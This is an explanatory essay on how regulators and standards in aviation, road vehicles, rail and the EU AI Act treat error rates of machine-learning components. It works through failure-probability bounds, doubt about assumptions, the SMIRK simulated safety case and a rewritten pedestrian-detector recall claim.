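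In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggested questions to ask applicants. Several concern the link between test error and field error, including whether the datasets are representative, whether the tests cover abnormal and edge cases, and how the operator will notice data drift or falling performance after deployment. The paper gives no threshold for a satisfactory answer.

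The industry standard that should fill in the details is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing it, the first issue covers only supervised learning in models that stop learning before use, and only up to level C. Its drafters consulted the public in August and September 2025 and aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists it as under development.

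The American regulator, the FAA, works case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins submitted the network's design and conditions of use, an account of its training data, and test results. The function is at level D and the pilot makes the decision, so the two sides could work out what evidence to accept at little risk.

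### Roads and railways

Three documents matter most for a pedestrian detector in a car. ISO 21448 (2022) requires developers to define how much remaining risk is acceptable and to set validation targets that would show the risk is within that limit, but it leaves the values to them. It also covers monitoring once the cars are on the road. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals specifically with AI in road vehicles and, according to SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026), covers safety over the whole life cycle. It also calls for an assurance argument, a structured case linking each safety claim to evidence. The SAE document describes test methods and has no mandatory requirements.

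UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also requires a safety case, and it adds safety performance indicators. These are measurements that show whether claims in the safety case still hold, and the developer sets a threshold for each. For example, a developer who claims a miss rate below 10⁻⁵ could label a random sample of encounters every month. Too many misses would refute the claim even if nobody had been hurt.

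*Artificial intelligence* (2023), a discussion note from the French national rail safety authority, EPSF, quotes the design objectives in EU law, which are 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for a function whose failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident and 10⁻⁷ if the accident would be critical, the next level down. An applicant may use a looser objective if it maintains the country's existing level of safety. EPSF then requires developers to demonstrate an accuracy level for each output of the learned component within a stated scope of use.

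An example from EPSF shows why EPSF asks for this output by output. A train continues normally when its camera system reports no obstacle, brakes when it reports a person, an animal, a tree or a rock, and speeds up when it reports smoke, because stopping beside a fire could set the train alight. Mistaking a person for a tree is therefore harmless, but mistaking a person for smoke could be deadly, and an overall accuracy would count the two errors equally. The safety case needs only the error rates of the outputs "no obstacle" and "smoke".

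EPSF also requires monitoring, because sensors age and new kinds of signal appear beside the track. After an accident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the model did, so the model has to stop learning before it enters service and the train has to record the model's inputs. According to the note, EPSF has no expertise in machine learning, and two central questions remain open. The binomial bound answers only the question of how many tests are enough when the true error may differ from the observed one. The other question is how to show that the training data represent the real conditions.

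### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and keep it throughout their life, but the Act does not specify what level is appropriate. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metric in the instructions for use. The Act also requires sufficiently representative data and a plan for monitoring after sale. A provider could satisfy the wording on declared accuracy with a figure such as "recall 0.999999", which is of little use to a buyer who does not know the conditions under which it was measured.

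The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* on 24 July 2026. Article 15 does not directly bind makers of cars, trains and aircraft, but lawmakers have to take it into account when they write the safety rules for each industry. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards doing so.

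| Rule | Latest status found up to December 2026 | What it asks about error |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper and NPA 2025-07 | guidance since 2024; proposed rules under review in September | process, monitoring, and a generalization bound of unspecified size |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | under development in June | process |
| ISO 21448 | published in 2022 | process, monitoring, and targets set by the developer |
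| ISO/PAS 8800 | published in 2024 | process and an assurance argument over the whole life cycle |
| UL 4600 | published; third edition from 2023 | safety case, and monitoring against the developer's thresholds |
| EPSF's note | discussion paper from 2023 | a demonstrated accuracy level for each output, and monitoring |
| EU AI Act | high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | a declared accuracy level, process and monitoring |

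### Numbers, process or a smaller role

Pai and Delseny et al. want developers to state a failure probability. The main advantage is that developers then have to state the assumptions behind the number. A certifier who reads "at most 5×10⁻⁶ per encounter, if 10% of encounters happen at night" can ask where the 10% came from. The danger is that people remember the number but forget the condition, and so mistake a recall of 0.999999 for a property of the detector alone.

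Aviation software rules rely on process instead. Under the standard DO-178C, developers trace every requirement to code and tests. The approach has a good record, and Butler and Finelli's calculation supports it, since a number that would take a million years to check offers little protection. But the process has less to examine in learned components. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can exercise every neuron in a network, so 100% test coverage may mean almost nothing. A disciplined process can still catch mislabelled data or a badly converted model, which test statistics might never reveal.

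A third approach is to ask less of the learned component. Collins did this by leaving the decision to the pilot, and EASA does it by excluding levels A and B. If the rest of the car could tolerate a miss rate of 10⁻³, about 3,000 encounters without a miss would demonstrate it. But the city car needs 1.7×10⁻⁹, so the other safeguards would have to prevent harm in all but one of every 600,000 misses. That claim also needs evidence, which is easier to get for a simple conventional safeguard than for a second neural network.

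The National Academies' 2025 report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, by the committee Pappas chaired, sets out a research agenda for bringing machine learning and safety engineering together but does not offer a finished certification method. Until there is one, the three approaches work best together. Giving the machine-learning system a smaller role makes its error target loose enough to test. The test result can then be stated as a probability, and a disciplined process protects the assumptions behind that probability.

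### Doubt about the assumptions

A 95% confidence bound allows for an unlucky sample but not for the possibility that its assumptions are wrong. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) worked out what such doubt does to a claim. Let y be the bound on the probability of failure per demand and x the assessor's probability that the bound does not hold. If it holds, the system fails with probability y at most. If it does not, and the assessor knows nothing about that case, the system might fail every time. Therefore

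failure probability ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With 5% doubt and the example test's bound of 4.7×10⁻⁶, the formula gives about 0.05. A test a hundred times larger would barely change this, because nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. By the same formula, engineers with 99% confidence in a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ can rely only on 10⁻², not on 10⁻³ as they sometimes assume. To rely on 10⁻³, they would need 99.9% confidence.

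The example claim rests on the seven assumptions listed at the start. If an assessor gives each a 1% chance of being false, the total doubt could be as high as 7%. To support a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, the total doubt would have to be about five in a million, and an assessor is unlikely to be that sure of a set of labels.

One could object that the worst case is unrealistic, since a detector does not miss everyone just because annotators overlooked some people. If the assessor can show that the miss rate is at most q even when the bound fails, a doubt of x adds x × q instead of x. With 5% doubt and q = 10⁻³, that is 5×10⁻⁵, which is a thousand times smaller than in the worst case but still 50 times the rate in the example claim. The evidence for q must not depend on the assumption in doubt.

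Another reply is that experience reduces doubt. Suppose the detector gets through n randomly chosen field encounters without a miss. A detector that misses everybody could not have done so, and the most damaging possibility left is a miss rate of about 1/n. The conservative Bayesian method described earlier for road deaths then gives

contribution of the doubt ≈ x/(1 − x) × 1/(2.7 × n)

With 5% doubt, 19,000 encounters reduce this contribution to about 10⁻⁶ and the overall limit from 0.05 to 5.7×10⁻⁶. Reaching that limit with the rule of three would take far more encounters, because the rule does not use the original test result. This is a strong reply to doubt about the mix of conditions, but it does not help if the doubt is about whether anyone would notice a miss.

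One can also object to combining doubt and failure rate in one number. A 5% doubt means there is a 5% chance that the bound is wrong for the whole fleet, not that the detector fails in 5% of encounters. A regulator may prefer to see the two figures separately, and I expect most would learn more that way. Even so, a regulator who approves twenty systems with 5% doubt about each should expect one of the bounds to be wrong.

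### A complete case in a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few complete safety cases that developers have published for a learned component. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second component rejects images that look unlike the training data. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method with stages for safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

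The ODD is deliberately tiny, with at most one pedestrian on a simple rural road in daylight and no other traffic. The main requirements for the network are:

- It may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, counted image by image.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image.
- It may report a false pedestrian in no more than 0.1% of images.

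The requirement for sequences is the stricter of the two on misses. If misses were independent and occurred in 7% of images, a sequence of five would contain two or more misses with probability

1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ = 4.2%

which is four times the limit. The network would need a miss rate of about 3.3% per image. If all five images always had the same result, it would need 1%. Setting a requirement for sequences therefore guards against correlated misses, which Pai's requirement for single images does not.

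These figures are thousands of times looser than the example claim, which can be reasonable for emergency braking. The driver is still supposed to brake, so a miss leaves the car no less safe than one without the system. A false alarm creates a new danger by stopping the car for no reason, so the limit on false alarms is much lower.

The conclusion in the title applies to the small simulated world that Borg and colleagues describe. All the images come from the simulator, so the case provides no evidence about real cameras, and the developers could set the frequency of every condition themselves. The recall requirements also apply only to people the radar has already detected, so a person it does not detect never reaches the network and does not count as one of the network's misses. The case is most useful as a public example of how the parts of an argument fit together, which others can inspect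 and criticize because the code and the safety case are both open.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) gave this kind of argument a more formal structure in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning for Highly Automated Driving Functions*. They write the claim as a contract. For every input i,

if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds

where A is the assumption about the input, M(i) is the model's output and G is the guarantee. For a pedestrian detector, A might be that the lens is clean and at least half the person is visible, and G that the detector finds the person in time to brake.

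No detector keeps such a promise for every input, so the guarantee has to become a probability. If it fails with probability y when A holds, and A itself fails in a share a of encounters, then

field miss rate ≤ (1 − a) × y + a

This has the same form as the formula for doubt, but developers can measure a by counting. With y = 4.7×10⁻⁶ and a dirty lens in one encounter in 1,000, the limit is about 10⁻³. Developers can always lower y by adding exclusions to A, such as people in dark clothes, but those encounters then count towards a. SMIRK's assumptions are so strong that a would be close to 1 on an ordinary street, and the contract would guarantee almost nothing.

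The contract is useful because it shows who has to supply which evidence. The detector's developers test y, while the carmaker has to show how often A fails and how the car responds. Burton and colleagues also stress that the evidence for each part should itself be examined, since a poor test may produce a good result.

### The example claim, rewritten

The original claim was a recall of 0.999999 over 1,000,000 samples. Suppose the developers repeat the test properly and again find one miss. A version for the certifier could then look like this:

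| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector misses at most 1.2×10⁻⁵ of pedestrians per encounter, with 95% confidence. |
| Unit | An encounter is one person in or about to enter the car's path. It counts as a miss unless the detector finds the person in at least 6 of 12 consecutive images while the car can still stop. |
| System | One named software version, with the cameras and processor used in the test. |
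| Conditions | Streets in named cities with limits up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather or rain. Snow and dense fog are excluded. |
| Sampling | 1,000,000 encounters chosen at random from a year of shadow-mode driving by a large fleet in those cities, so that few come from the same drive. Nobody used them to train or choose the model. |
| Assumptions | Next year's conditions match the sampled year's. Misses are independent between encounters. Labelling errors and unnoticed fog stay within the limits below. |
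| Monitoring | Annotators label 500,000 randomly chosen encounters every three months without seeing the detector's output. |
| Withdrawal | The claim lapses after a year, after any change to the model, cameras or processor, if an assumption proves false, or if a quarterly sample contains eight or more misses. |

The limit of 1.2×10⁻⁵ is the sum of three parts:

| Source of misses | Limit | Basis |
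|---|---|---|
| Labelled pedestrians | 6.0×10⁻⁶ | one miss in 1,000,000 |
| Pedestrians missing from the labels | 5.0×10⁻⁶ | at most one in 10,000 omitted, of whom the detector misses at most 5% |
| Fog that the car fails to notice | 1.0×10⁻⁶ | dense fog in at most one encounter in 1,000, unnoticed in 1% of those, with 10% of people then missed |

The first limit is higher than the earlier 4.7×10⁻⁶ because the three parts share the permitted 5% chance of error. Each part is allowed a 1-in-60 chance of being wrong, so by the union bound the sum holds with at least 95% confidence. For the same reason, auditors would have to check about 41,000 pedestrians for missing labels instead of 30,000. The detector's miss rates among unlabelled people and in fog are the weakest figures in the table, and a certifier should ask about them first.

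The withdrawal rule also follows from a calculation. If the detector misses labelled pedestrians at the limit of 6.0×10⁻⁶, a quarterly sample contains three misses on average, and about 1% of samples contain eight or more. If the rate rises to 3×10⁻⁵, 98% of samples contain eight or more. A smaller rise may go unnoticed for several quarters. At the pace of the KITTI recheck, each sample takes about 32,000 hours to label, so the developers would want a faster method and would have to show that it overlooks no more people than the slower one.

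A certifier who doubts the assumptions can ask for a small fleet with safety drivers first, and let it grow as the quarterly samples come in. The certifier can also use the rewritten claim to work out how reliably the rest of the car must keep misses from causing harm. At 60 encounters an hour, a miss rate of 1.2×10⁻⁵ allows 7.2×10⁻⁴ misses per hour. To meet an objective of 10⁻⁷ harmful events per hour, the carmaker must show that no more than one miss in 7,200 leads to harm.
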